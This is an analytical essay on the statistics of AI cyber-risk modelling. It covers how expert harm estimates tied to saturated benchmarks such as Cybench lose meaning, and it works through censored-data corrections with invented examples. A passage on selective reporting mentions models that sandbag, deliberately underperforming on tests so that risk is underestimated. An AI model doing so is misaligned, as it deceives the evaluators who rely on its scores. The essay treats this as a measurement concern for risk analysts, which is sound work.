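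The four missing tasks may make little difference to a criminal. The word "hardest" causes a bigger problem, because it sets an upper limit on the model's capability as well as a lower one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines the hardest task a model can perform as one that it solves more than nine times out of ten, along with the easier ones, while it "will most often fail or make mistakes on any harder tasks". The paper appeared nine months after the pilot, and the pilot's experts may never have seen this definition, but the question they answered implies much the same.

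A model with a perfect score does not fit that description, because it doesn't fail on the harder tasks. The experts estimated h(θ) at one value of θ, while a perfect score gives only a lower bound on θ. If harm rises with capability, the estimate for Frog WAF is too low for a model that solves every task, unless the experts were imagining a more capable model than the one they were told to consider. Their answers don't show how far too low the estimate is.

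The methodology paper also contains a looser wording, in an example question about a model that "could perform all tasks up to task X". Every stronger model also meets this condition, so it sets no upper limit on capability. But the prompt for simulated experts is as strict as the definition. It describes the task as the model's "capability CEILING" (the limit of the model, not of the benchmark) and adds that the model will make errors or fail on anything harder. An expert could reasonably answer the two versions differently.

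Real models rarely fit the strict version at any level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the Cybench tasks with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. Its success rate falls gradually as solve times increase, rather than dropping to zero after a particular task.

The Rasch model makes the same prediction. A 90% chance on a task requires a capability 2.2 logits above the task's difficulty. On the five invented tasks with difficulties from −2 to 2, an AI model with a 90% chance on the middle task has a 77% chance on the next one up and a 55% chance on the hardest, so it doesn't "most often fail" on any of them. No AI model on this benchmark could therefore have the middle task as its hardest in the strict sense. The experts had to imagine a kind of AI model that the usual theory of test scores rules out unless the tasks are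 far apart in difficulty.

### The nine-scenario study

The pilot covered one step of one attack. In their December 2025 study, Murray and colleagues built complete models of nine kinds of attack, from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs. They approached 43 human experts, and nine worked on one of the models, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. With ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

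This took the experts so long that the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the role of five different security specialists, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

For each scenario, the study compares a baseline without useful AI with two levels of capability. It links some risk factors to Cybench and others to BountyBench, which tests whether a model can detect, exploit or repair real flaws that companies had paid people to find. It uses only BountyBench's detection tasks, the hardest of the three kinds. The table shows the levels for the simulated experts.

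| Level | Hardest Cybench task solved | Hardest BountyBench task solved |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art, autumn 2025 | Labyrinth Linguist (19th of 42) | paddle (14th of 47) |
| Saturated | Randsubware (38th of 42) | pytorch (47th of 47) |

The Cybench list has 42 tasks because the online collection includes two that the original paper leaves out. Four tasks are again harder than the one used to represent saturation. BountyBench is the only benchmark where the saturated level refers to the last task in the ranking. It has no first solve times, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty and asked a specialist to check part of the order.

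To estimate the risk from a real model, an analyst has to convert its score into the hardest task it is assumed to solve. In the simplest conversion Murray and colleagues describe, a model that solves 20 of the 42 tasks counts as having solved the 20 easiest, and the analyst uses the estimates for the hardest of those tasks that has any. Every model that solves 38 or more tasks gets the estimates for Randsubware, so the risk model is also top-coded, slightly below the benchmark's maximum score.

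This conversion counts any task the tester did not run as a failure. Anthropic ran 35 tasks on Claude Mythos Preview and the model never failed, so the conversion scores it 35 out of 42 and assigns it the estimates for the 35th task, EzMaze. That leaves it below the saturated level. Another of the paper's methods, which uses success rates on easy, medium and hard tasks, would place it at the top. The methods agreed closely for Sonnet 4.5, which failed many tasks, but they give different results for a model with a perfect score on a reduced set.

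### What the study found at saturation

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected yearly damage was higher with state-of-the-art AI than without it, and higher still with AI that saturated the benchmark. The simulated experts often attributed the second rise to bottlenecks. For an attack on a large power company, they judged that current models could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but a model that saturated the benchmark probably could. No single risk factor explained the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a first attempt for others to criticise.

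In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, state-of-the-art AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools might get in the attackers' way. But part of the reduction came from the way the study turns ranges into averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

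Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 2, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 15, which gives a mean of 4. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the mean drops to 2. The expected damage halves even though the expert's best guess has not changed. The same effect can hide a real increase, so some of the published increases may be too small.

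The human experts' comments on the ransomware scenario suggest which risk factors could still grow if a model is more capable than the benchmark can measure. Some experts put the chance of success at particular steps close to 100% for a model that solves the hardest tasks, which leaves almost no room for a stronger model to raise it. Some named obstacles to becoming an attacker that AI does not remove, such as the deposit of one bitcoin that the ransomware group LockBit demanded from new partners. Others expected newcomers to work without such a group, so the number of attackers could still grow. The number of attempts and the damage per attack also have no fixed upper limit, and the experts thought automation could increase the number of attempts.

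Experts disagreed much more about such quantities than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects real uncertainty about what the hardest tasks imply for attacks. They also point out that probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how far experts can differ about them.

### Human and simulated experts

The researchers had estimates from both human and simulated experts for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

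Such differences compound because the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates were 70% lower than the human experts' for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success, their total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human one, or about 37 times lower. The actual gap in the estimated increase in damage could exceed a factor of ten.

The human totals were also very uneven, with at least three quarters of them below the mean. This can happen when a few experts expect far more damage than the rest, because the computer picks one expert at random for each set of values it draws and uses only that person's ranges. If eight experts expect damage to double and a ninth expects it to grow fiftyfold, the mean increase is more than sevenfold.

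The human experts' distributions became more heavy-tailed as capability increased, with more weight on extreme values. Murray and colleagues find this natural, since nobody had yet seen a model at the saturated level. The simulated experts did not show this pattern, and were least uncertain about the state of the art. Eight of the nine scenarios have only simulated estimates, so the published spread at saturation probably understates how unsure human specialists would be. Even the human ranges cover only uncertainty about what a model of a stated capability would do, and were not meant to include uncertainty about how far beyond the benchmark a model might be.

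The choice between human and simulated experts also affects which side of the pilot's dispute the estimates favour. According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts are much more sceptical than the humans about the usefulness of models that saturate Cybench, because it consists only of contest tasks, which was Group B's argument.

To test part of the process, the researchers replaced three of twelve baseline probabilities in one scenario with false ones and warned a human reviewer that some values might be wrong. The reviewer objected to all three. For one step, the researchers had raised the chance of success from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer proposed 60%. This is some evidence that a specialist can recognise a bad estimate for attacks that already happen, but reviewers had no experience to compare with the estimates at the saturated level.

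### The rule against saturated benchmarks

Murray and colleagues knew that a saturated benchmark is a poor basis for such estimates. Their methodology paper includes the criterion that a benchmark be "unsaturated", with the top models scoring well below the maximum. Cybench met this criterion in 2025, since the best score they cite is 60%, but no longer met it by February 2026, two months after the study appeared. The criterion applies when analysts choose a benchmark, and the paper offers no rule for what to do with finished estimates once the benchmark is saturated.

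The study's long list of limitations doesn't cover models that can do more than the hardest task requires, either. The list includes poor data, new defences, attacks of a kind never seen before, and rare but catastrophic losses. The closest item is about the choice of benchmark. Murray and colleagues write that consistently low estimates might mean the tasks do not cover a wide enough range of difficulty. They count it as an advantage of benchmarks that experts can make estimates for capabilities nobody has yet observed, but this applies only up to the last task they asked the experts about.

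The published results for the saturated level assume success on both Cybench and BountyBench, so a perfect Cybench score is not enough to apply them. The best BountyBench result in the study is 12.5%, from OpenAI's o3 running in its Codex coding tool, which found five flaws with three attempts at each. Murray and colleagues noted that the leaderboard had no results for newer models and that they were probably underestimating the state of the art. The 12.5% therefore doesn't show how well 2026 models perform, and an analyst needs a current BountyBench result before applying the saturated figures to any of them.

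The missing half may well matter more. In the ransomware scenario, the human estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is closer to real attacks, or because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty. The risk model treats the two benchmarks separately, so an analyst can set Cybench to its highest level and BountyBench to a lower one.

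BountyBench may also provide a way to test the estimates. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI models saturate BountyBench, criminal groups will, on average, carry out substantially more attacks in which they both steal and encrypt the victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If criminals gain access to a model that saturates BountyBench and no rise follows, the estimates were probably too high, or defenders improved at the same time.

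### Estimates that depend on people's success

Luca Righetti's 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. This condition is based on what people can do with the model's help rather than on a test score.

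Two models with perfect scores on the same biology test can help students by different amounts. Suppose 5% of students succeed without AI, 15% with the first model and 40% with the second. The increases are 10 and 35 percentage points, and an analyst would ask experts to estimate the probability of harm separately for each. If the analyst asked for an estimate conditional on the test score instead, both models would get the same one.

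This scale also has a maximum, since no more than 100% of the students can succeed, but the risk factor reaches its maximum at the same point. A stronger model cannot raise the share of students who can make that pathogen, although it might help them make a more dangerous one or help people with less training make it. On Cybench, by contrast, the scores stop rising while the attackers' chance of success may still be far below its maximum.

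The drawback is that to find out which condition holds, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them the model and compare the results. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks partly because such studies take a lot of resources and apply to a single model, which a newer one soon replaces. For some of their scenarios, such as espionage by a leading state, no realistic study is possible. Experts can still make their estimates for several sizes of effect before the model is available, which leaves only the measurement to do afterward.

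## Four meanings of the probability of harm given a top score

Analysts who can't run trials with people have to work from the test score. They must then decide what they mean by "the probability of harm given a perfect score", which can refer to at least four quantities. The published elicitation studies don't separate these quantities, so the definitions below come from ordinary probability theory. The numbers in the examples are invented.

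Let c be the lowest capability at which a model solves every task. Assume for now that the benchmark has a sharp cut-off, so every model at or above c gets a perfect score and no weaker model does. As before, h(θ) is the probability of harm at capability θ.

### The four readings

The threshold value is h(c), the probability of harm for a model that only just solves every benchmark task. An expert who estimates it has to picture one particular capability level.

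The tail average is the mean of h over all the models with perfect scores:

tail average = ∫ h(θ) g(θ) dθ, taken from θ = c upwards

The tail distribution g describes how capability varies among the models above the ceiling. If two thirds of them have capability a and one third have capability b, the tail average is ⅔ h(a) + ⅓ h(b).

The guaranteed minimum is the lowest value of h at or above c. If harm rises with capability, this is h(c), the same number as the threshold value. But the threshold value describes only a model at c, while the guaranteed minimum is a lower bound for every model that can solve all the tasks. If h(c) is 0.40, for example, every such model has a probability of harm of at least 0.40.

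The bare-score probability is the probability of harm given only that a model got a perfect score, by whatever means. It does without the sharp cut-off:

P(harm | perfect score) = Σ h(θ) P(perfect score | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(perfect score | θ) P(θ)

The sums run over all levels of capability, including those below c, because a weaker model can get a perfect score through luck or leaked answers.

### The same score with stronger models

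Suppose that models with perfect scores come in four levels of capability, with harm probabilities of 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. The lowest level is c. Soon after the first perfect scores, 80% of these models are at the lowest level and 20% at the next one up. The tail average is

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.43

Developers then release stronger models, until the four levels hold 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. The tail average is now

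0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.655

All of these models score 100%, and the probability of harm at each level is unchanged. An analyst reading the leaderboard would see no reason to revise the 0.43.

The bare-score probability also depends on weaker models that get perfect scores. Suppose there are 80 models at or above c and another 40 just below it, where the probability of harm is 0.20. Half of the 40 get a perfect score because some answers have leaked. Of the 100 models with perfect scores, 20 are then below c, so the bare-score probability is 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.384 for the early spread and 0.564 for the later one.

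| Reading | Early (80/20/0/0) | Later (10/30/40/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold value | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tail average | 0.43 | 0.655 |
| Guaranteed minimum | at least 0.40 | at least 0.40 |
| Bare-score probability | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The early bare-score probability is lower than the guaranteed minimum. The two are consistent because the guarantee covers only models that can really do the tasks. An analyst has to rule out leaks before using the guarantee.

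### From the expert's question to the analyst's answer

An expert can give an estimate in one sense and somebody else can use it in another. The strict question in the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues is about a model that mostly fails on anything harder than the named task, so the answer is something like the threshold value. The looser wording is about a model that can perform all tasks up to a given one. Every stronger model also fits that description, so the expert has to average over them, which gives a tail average.

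The same paper says risk models should let us claim, for example, that if a model scores above some level, we can be 90% confident that the expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. This claim covers every model above the level, so it needs a guaranteed minimum. An analyst who applies the pilot's 40–65% to a new model, knowing only that it has a perfect score, is using the estimate as a bare-score probability.

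The risk model allows some averaging. In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues represent each benchmark by a variable whose possible values are the hardest task an AI model can complete. An analyst can set this variable to a single task or spread probability over several, either to express uncertainty about one AI model or to represent a mixture of models that attackers use. But the list of values ends with the task that represents saturation, so the analyst has to assign much stronger AI models to that last task too. In the invented example, the risk model would treat all four levels as the first and give 0.40 for both spreads.

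### How a perfect score comes about

Heitjan and Rubin's *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (1991) gives a general statistical theory of coarse data, where the observer learns only a set of values that contains the true one. Rounded ages, censored lifetimes and missing answers are examples. An analyst may treat such an observation simply as the fact that the true value lies in the set, and ignore how the observation came about, if every true value in the set would have produced it with the same probability. Heitjan and Rubin call this condition coarsening at random.

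*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show what happens when the condition fails. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and always opens another door without a car, opens door 3. The car is now twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, though the contestant may think each has a probability of one half. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3 and would have chosen door 3 only half the time.

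A benchmark with a sharp cut-off meets the condition, because every model at or above c is certain to score 100%. The analyst can then treat a score of 100% as equivalent to knowing that θ is at least c, and the tail average is the right quantity. The analyst still needs to get g from another source.

Real benchmarks don't meet this condition. In the Rasch example with five tasks, a model at θ = 2 had a 30% chance of a perfect score and a model at θ = 4 had an 82% chance. If the two kinds of model are equally common, 73% of those with perfect scores are at θ = 4. If the probability of harm is 0.40 at θ = 2 and 0.55 at θ = 4, the correct average is 0.51, while an analyst who weighted the two levels equally would get 0.475. Leaked answers lower this average because they add weak models to the group with perfect scores.

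Selective reporting can cause a bigger error. Suppose that, in the later spread of 10/30/40/20, developers publish scores for every model at the two lowest levels, half of those at the third, and none at the top level. The average over the published perfect scores is then 0.575 instead of 0.655, because the most dangerous models are missing. Models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on tests, would be missing too. Murray and colleagues warn that sandbagging, or too little effort by testers to bring out a model's abilities, could cause underestimates in all their risk models at once.

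### Why a single number has no fixed meaning

The examples rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Harm depends on the score only through capability.
2. Harm rises with capability.
3. Nobody knows the tail distribution, and it changes as developers release new models.

If the first premise holds, the probability of harm given a perfect score is an average of h, weighted by how common each capability is among the models with that score. If harm also rises with capability, different weights give different averages. And if the weights are unknown and changing, so is the average. So a single number that experts once gave for "a model with a perfect score" has no fixed meaning. An estimate tied to c doesn't have this problem, but an analyst can't apply it to every other model with the same score.

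A score can affect the probability of harm even when capability stays the same, because people act on scores. According to Murray and colleagues, AI companies usually test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and add safeguards if it has. Of two equally capable models, the one with the higher score may therefore be harder to misuse. But a published score of 100% could also attract criminals who would otherwise have chosen another model. The elicited estimates leave out safeguards, so an analyst who applies them to a real release has to adjust for safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the probability that attackers get unrestricted access.

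Treating capability as a single quantity is a further simplification. The nine-scenario study generally uses Cybench for risk factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. The study found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and assumed that hacking scores give some indication of that skill too. But two models with equal hacking skill may write phishing emails of very different quality. We could keep the premise by letting θ stand for a list of skills, but the tail distribution would then have to describe how they vary together, which is much harder to know.

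With everything else fixed, harm should rise with capability. A stronger model can do whatever a weaker one can, so attackers with free use of it should do at least as well. The human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario fit this, since they imply a total risk that rises with every harder task. The simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have judged how relevant the named task was to the attack, or judged its difficulty more accurately than the official ranking. They also note that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have led them to give rising estimates. The steady rise in the human experts' estimates is therefore fairly weak evidence about real attacks.

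The argument also holds only if harm keeps rising as capability increases above c, and for some attacks it may not. In discussing how ransomware groups first get into a network, the human experts expected almost no help from a model that solves only the easier tasks. They expected the help to jump as models became more capable, then level off. If c is in the range where the help has levelled off, a stronger model adds little.

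Suppose an attack has two steps, breaking in and taking over the network. A model at c raises the chance of breaking in to 95%, while the victim's monitoring keeps the chance of the second step at 42% whatever model the attackers use. Then h(c) is 0.95 × 0.42, or about 0.40, and a model that always breaks in would raise the probability of harm only to 0.42. The tested skill is no longer the bottleneck, so the tail average lies between about 0.40 and 0.42 for every possible tail distribution, and one number is good enough.

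Now suppose that still stronger models also raise the second step's chance of success to 85%. The probability of harm can then reach 0.85, and the tail distribution matters as much as before. The experts' discussion of privilege escalation, in which attackers gain administrator rights, shows how this could happen. Some argued that success at this step depends mainly on how the victim has set up its systems, so AI would add little unless it could find flaws that nobody yet knows about. On that view, h is flat until models can find such flaws, and then it jumps. A perfect Cybench score doesn't show whether a model has passed that point, so an analyst who relies on a plateau needs a reason to think it continues.

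Better defences cause a different problem, because they change h itself. The nine-scenario study doesn't model how defenders react, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Suppose better defences have reduced the four harm probabilities to 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 by the time of the later spread. The tail average is now 0.42, almost the same as the original 0.43, so an analyst who never updated the old estimate would be nearly right by coincidence. The threshold value and the guaranteed minimum, which looked stable in the table, have both fallen from 0.40 to 0.25.

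So the guaranteed minimum holds only for the defences and criminal habits that the experts had in mind. As an example of how quickly these habits change, Murray and colleagues cite the ransomware group Cl0p, which was known for encrypting its victims' data as well as stealing it, but now increasingly just steals it. They conclude that risk models will need constant updating.

The tail distribution has changed, because Claude Mythos Preview has joined Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% and is probably more capable. Analysts have some information about the models above the ceiling from release dates and other tests, and they can use statistical methods to turn it into an estimate of the distribution if they make further assumptions. While only two or three models have perfect scores, analysts don't need a distribution, because they can ask experts about each model. The problem is hardest when analysts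 prepare estimates in advance for models that don't exist yet.

### Averages multiplied along a chain

Multiplying tail averages in a risk model causes a further error. Suppose half the models with perfect scores give attackers a 40% chance of success at each of two steps, and the other half give them a 90% chance. The average chance per step is 65%, and 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42. But attackers complete both steps with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 using the weaker models and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 using the stronger ones, so the true average is 0.485. With five such steps, multiplying the averages gives 0.12, while the correct answer is 0.30.

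The product of the step probabilities is too low because the same models are good at every step. Murray and colleagues note that stating the benchmark score in the question helps to account for this dependence between steps. This works if the score determines the model's capability, but above the benchmark's ceiling it doesn't, so the steps remain dependent.

An expert could correct for this. Attackers who have completed the first step are more likely to have one of the stronger models, so the right estimate for the second step is 75% rather than 65%. Few experts are likely to infer this without prompting. The same problem affects the number of attackers, since a stronger model may both attract more criminals and make each more successful. The methodology paper acknowledges that its risk models don't include this link.

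### The Bayesian objection

For a subjective Bayesian, a probability is one person's degree of belief, which can be conditioned on any evidence. An expert who learns that a model has a perfect score can judge how likely the model is to be at each level of capability, then average the probability of harm across those levels, weighted by how likely each one is. The expert doesn't need to know the true tail distribution to do this. Experts also average over the skill of criminal gangs and the quality of their victims' defences, and people still treat those estimates as meaningful.

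As the objection says, the number exists and the expert isn't confused. But the number combines the expert's belief about harm with a belief about the tail, and the record contains only the combined number. This is a bigger problem for the tail than for the skill of gangs, because the score was supposed to determine which model the experts pictured, and a perfect score doesn't. Suppose three experts answer as follows.

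| Expert | Harm at the four levels | Assumed spread | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 | 80/20/0/0 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 | 10/30/40/20 | 0.655 |
| C | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 10/30/40/20 | 0.43 |

Experts A and B agree completely about harm, and their estimates differ only because they disagree about which models will exist. Experts A and C disagree about both but give the same estimate. In the elicitation procedure that Murray and colleagues describe, the facilitators look for estimates on which the experts differ most and steer the discussion towards them. Here they would have A and B discuss harm, and would see no reason to question A and C. Murray and colleagues claim that one of the main benefits of publishing numbers is that experts can "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", but these estimates would not show them where they disagree.

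The experts in the pilot by Murray and colleagues seem to have disagreed about harm itself, since the question named the hardest task the model could solve. Confusion is more likely with the looser wording, or when an interviewer asks only about models that "saturate" a benchmark.

The belief about the tail also depends on when it was formed. In the methodology paper, the prompt for simulated experts sets the date as June 2025. Published Cybench scores were far below 100% then, so anything a simulated expert assumed about models beyond the benchmark was a guess about the future. The paper also states, in explaining its choice of scenarios, that it is concerned with the following 12 months. An analyst who looks up the estimate in late 2026 gets a number that still depends on the 2025 guess. The prompt records the date, but it includes no question about how capable the simulated experts think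 models with perfect scores will be.

Bayesians have their own reason to want the two beliefs apart. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), gave a rule for changing one's mind when new information alters the probabilities of some underlying states but not the probability of an outcome given each state. Applied here, it is

new P(harm) = Σ h(θ) × new P(θ)

If Expert A learns that the spread is now 10/30/40/20, A can use this rule to update from 0.43 to 0.655. Someone who knows only the 0.43 can't make this update, because countless combinations of harm probabilities and spreads produce that number. Expert C's combination is one of them, and C's answer already accounts for the stronger models.

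### Which models to average over

Even if h were known exactly, an analyst would have to decide which models to include in the average. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. In his example, John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct, but whether he should go depends on which one is used.

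"Models with a perfect score" is also a reference class, and it can be defined in several ways. All of the following use the same four harm probabilities.

| Models included | Spread over the four levels | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| All models in the later spread | 10/30/40/20 | 0.655 |
| Only those open to the public, if developers restrict the top two levels | 25/75/0/0 | 0.51 |
| All models, after an equal number of small, cheap ones reach the lowest level | 55/15/20/10 | 0.53 |
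| Only the strongest models | 0/0/0/100 | 0.85 |

The row with the cheap models shows that the tail average can fall while the danger grows. All the earlier models remain and attackers have more to choose from, but the new models at the lowest level reduce the average from 0.655 to 0.53. If attackers choose the strongest model they can get, the average over all models is of little use to a defender, and 0.85 is closer to the probability the defender faces. If attackers can't get the strongest models, 0.51 may still be too low, since they would prefer the better of the two public levels, where the probability is 0.55.

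Safety tests raise the same issue in a simpler form. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 such tests and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. They object to calling such a rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour because it describes the test's prompts, not users' requests. They propose multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in practice.

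For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the share was 2.2% for prompts about self-harm and 4.9% for hateful content, roughly a twofold difference. But in a large collection of real conversations, requests for hateful content were almost three times as common as those about self-harm. Adjusting for this gives rates of about one in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hateful content, a sixfold difference. The corresponding adjustment for a hacking benchmark would be to weight models by how much attackers use them, but there is far less data on that.

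In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's patient, that would mean finding figures for Englishmen with tuberculosis. For an AI model, the narrowest class is the model itself, and there are no statistics on the harm it causes until criminals have used it. There is also little data on wider classes.

The reference class problem remains even if probabilities are only degrees of belief. Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that Bayesian probabilities also depend on what they are conditioned on. He concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic ones, so a probability is always relative to some stated condition. "A perfect score on Cybench" is a legitimate condition, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model needs the probability of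 harm at that model's own capability, which may be far from any average over other models with the same score.

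## Statistical corrections when the score is a censored predictor

To find the probability of harm at a particular model's capability, an analyst has to infer that capability from a score that may be capped at the benchmark's maximum. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers have spent decades developing corrections for capped data. The right correction depends on whether the score is the outcome the analyst wants to explain, as in a plot of capability against time, or the predictor, as when the analyst uses it to predict harm. A ceiling makes the estimated slope too shallow when the score is the outcome and too steep when it is the predictor.

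Researchers don't seem to have applied these corrections to AI benchmarks and harm yet, so the AI examples below apply general theory to invented numbers. Suppose developers release one model per quarter, each model is one unit more capable than the last, and each unit of capability adds 0.1 to the probability of harm. The benchmark records capability exactly up to 5 and shows 5 for anything higher.

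| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Recorded capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

### Capability as the outcome

The usual way to estimate a growth rate is ordinary least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is 1 unit per quarter for the true capabilities, but 25/42, or about 0.60, for the recorded values. Progress seems about 40% slower than it is because the last four models all have the same recorded value.

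The standard correction is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin published in 1958. As Jacobson and Zou (2023) recount in *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood*, Tobin wanted to know how household spending on durable goods depends on income, and most poor households spent nothing on them in a given year. His data had a floor at zero, but the same method works for a ceiling. It assumes that the true value follows a straight line plus bell-shaped random scatter with standard deviation σ, and that the recorded value stops at the ceiling c:

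y* = a + b × t + scatter

y = min(y*, c)

The likelihood of a line with intercept a and slope b is then

L = ∏ (1/σ) φ((yᵢ − a − b tᵢ)/σ) × ∏ [1 − Φ((c − a − b tᵢ)/σ)]

The first product runs over the uncapped models and the second over the capped ones. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. An uncapped model contributes a density, which is highest when the line passes through its recorded value. A capped model contributes the probability that its true value is c or more. Unlike least squares, the Tobit likelihood doesn't penalise a line for passing above a capped point.

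The true line predicts 8 for the last model, so with σ set to 1, the chance that this model reaches the ceiling is 0.999. The least-squares line predicts 5.8, which gives a chance of 0.80. For the fifth model, the chances are 0.50 under the true line and 0.17 under the least-squares line. Over all eight models, the likelihood of the true line is about 21 times that of the least-squares line. If σ is estimated too, the Tobit slope is exactly 1, because the true line fits the four uncapped models perfectly and puts the others at or above the ceiling.

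Dropping the capped models and fitting a line to the rest would also give a slope of 1 here, but only because the invented data have no scatter. Suppose developers release two models per quarter, one a unit above the trend and one a unit below. Keeping the capped models then gives a slope of 0.59, and dropping them gives 0.73. In the fourth and fifth quarters, only the stronger model has reached the ceiling, so dropping the capped models leaves only the models below the trend in those quarters. *Censoring and Selection*, a set of econometrics notes, gives the general result that least squares is biased for a censored outcome whether the analyst keeps the capped cases or drops them.

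The Tobit model estimates the hidden part of the trend by assuming that it continues the visible part. If capability accelerated, so that the eight true values were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 20, the benchmark would record the same values as before and the Tobit slope would still be 1. A straight line is also a doubtful assumption for Cybench, where Claude models' scores stayed flat for half a year and then more than tripled.

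### Tobit estimates in recent studies

Ceiling effects are common in psychology. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a review that found them in at least a quarter of memory tasks with lists of 9 to 15 words. Recent studies show how much a Tobit correction can change the results.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a story about their own lives during a cyberattack on satellites, while an AI system suggested how to continue. A comparison group used the same system to write about something unrelated. Everyone then gave their views on satellite cybersecurity on sliders from 0 to 100. When asked how important the issue was to them personally, 24.8% of the first group chose the maximum, against 13.7% of the comparison group. The estimated effect of the writing task was 0.62 standard deviations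 with least squares and 0.72 with a Tobit model that treated both ends of the slider as limits. The Tobit estimate was higher on all seven questions, by 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations.

In an earlier experiment on science funding, the same researchers had found almost no effect on one question and wondered whether a ceiling was hiding a larger one. About 27% of participants in each group had chosen the maximum. The Tobit and least-squares estimates were both 0.02, so the correction gave no evidence that the ceiling had hidden a larger effect. The researchers could not check the result of either experiment against people's true attitudes, because the slider could not record attitudes stronger than 100.

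*Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* reports a much larger change. In that study, 28.8% of 4,059 mood ratings after class were at the top of a seven-point scale, and the estimated effect of mood before class on mood afterwards was 0.28 in a multilevel model and 0.63 in a Tobit model. The ceiling may not explain the whole difference. Multilevel models usually give each student a separate baseline, while the Tobit analysis allowed for repeated ratings only in its margins of error, so the 0.63 may include lasting differences between cheerful and less cheerful children.

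The Tobit model's assumptions also fit benchmarks imperfectly. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study with an example from joint replacement, stresses that the underlying response has to be truly continuous. A benchmark of 40 tasks, each attempted once, has only 41 possible scores. Those scores also level off gradually near the top, as in the Rasch model, rather than rising in equal steps with capability up to a sharp limit. The study found that a simple Tobit model did not fix one common analysis of change, but a multilevel version could recover the true effects under specific assumptions. Because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios", it recommends using a measure without a ceiling wherever one is available.

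### The score as the predictor

A risk analyst instead uses the score as the predictor and harm as the outcome. In the invented data, the true slope is 0.1 per unit of capability, but regressing harm on recorded capability gives 2.5/17.5, or 0.143. The four models recorded at 5 have an average probability of harm of 0.65, which corresponds to a capability of 6.5, so fitting them at 5 makes the line too steep.

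The fitted line is

harm = −0.086 + 0.143 × score

and it is wrong even for models whose scores are exact. For the model that scores 4 it gives 0.49, though the truth is 0.40, and for the model that scores 1 it gives 0.06 instead of 0.10. At the ceiling it gives 0.63, too high for the weakest of the four top models (0.50) and too low for the strongest (0.80). If the analyst later learns that a model's capability is 8 and puts that into the equation, the "probability" is 1.06.

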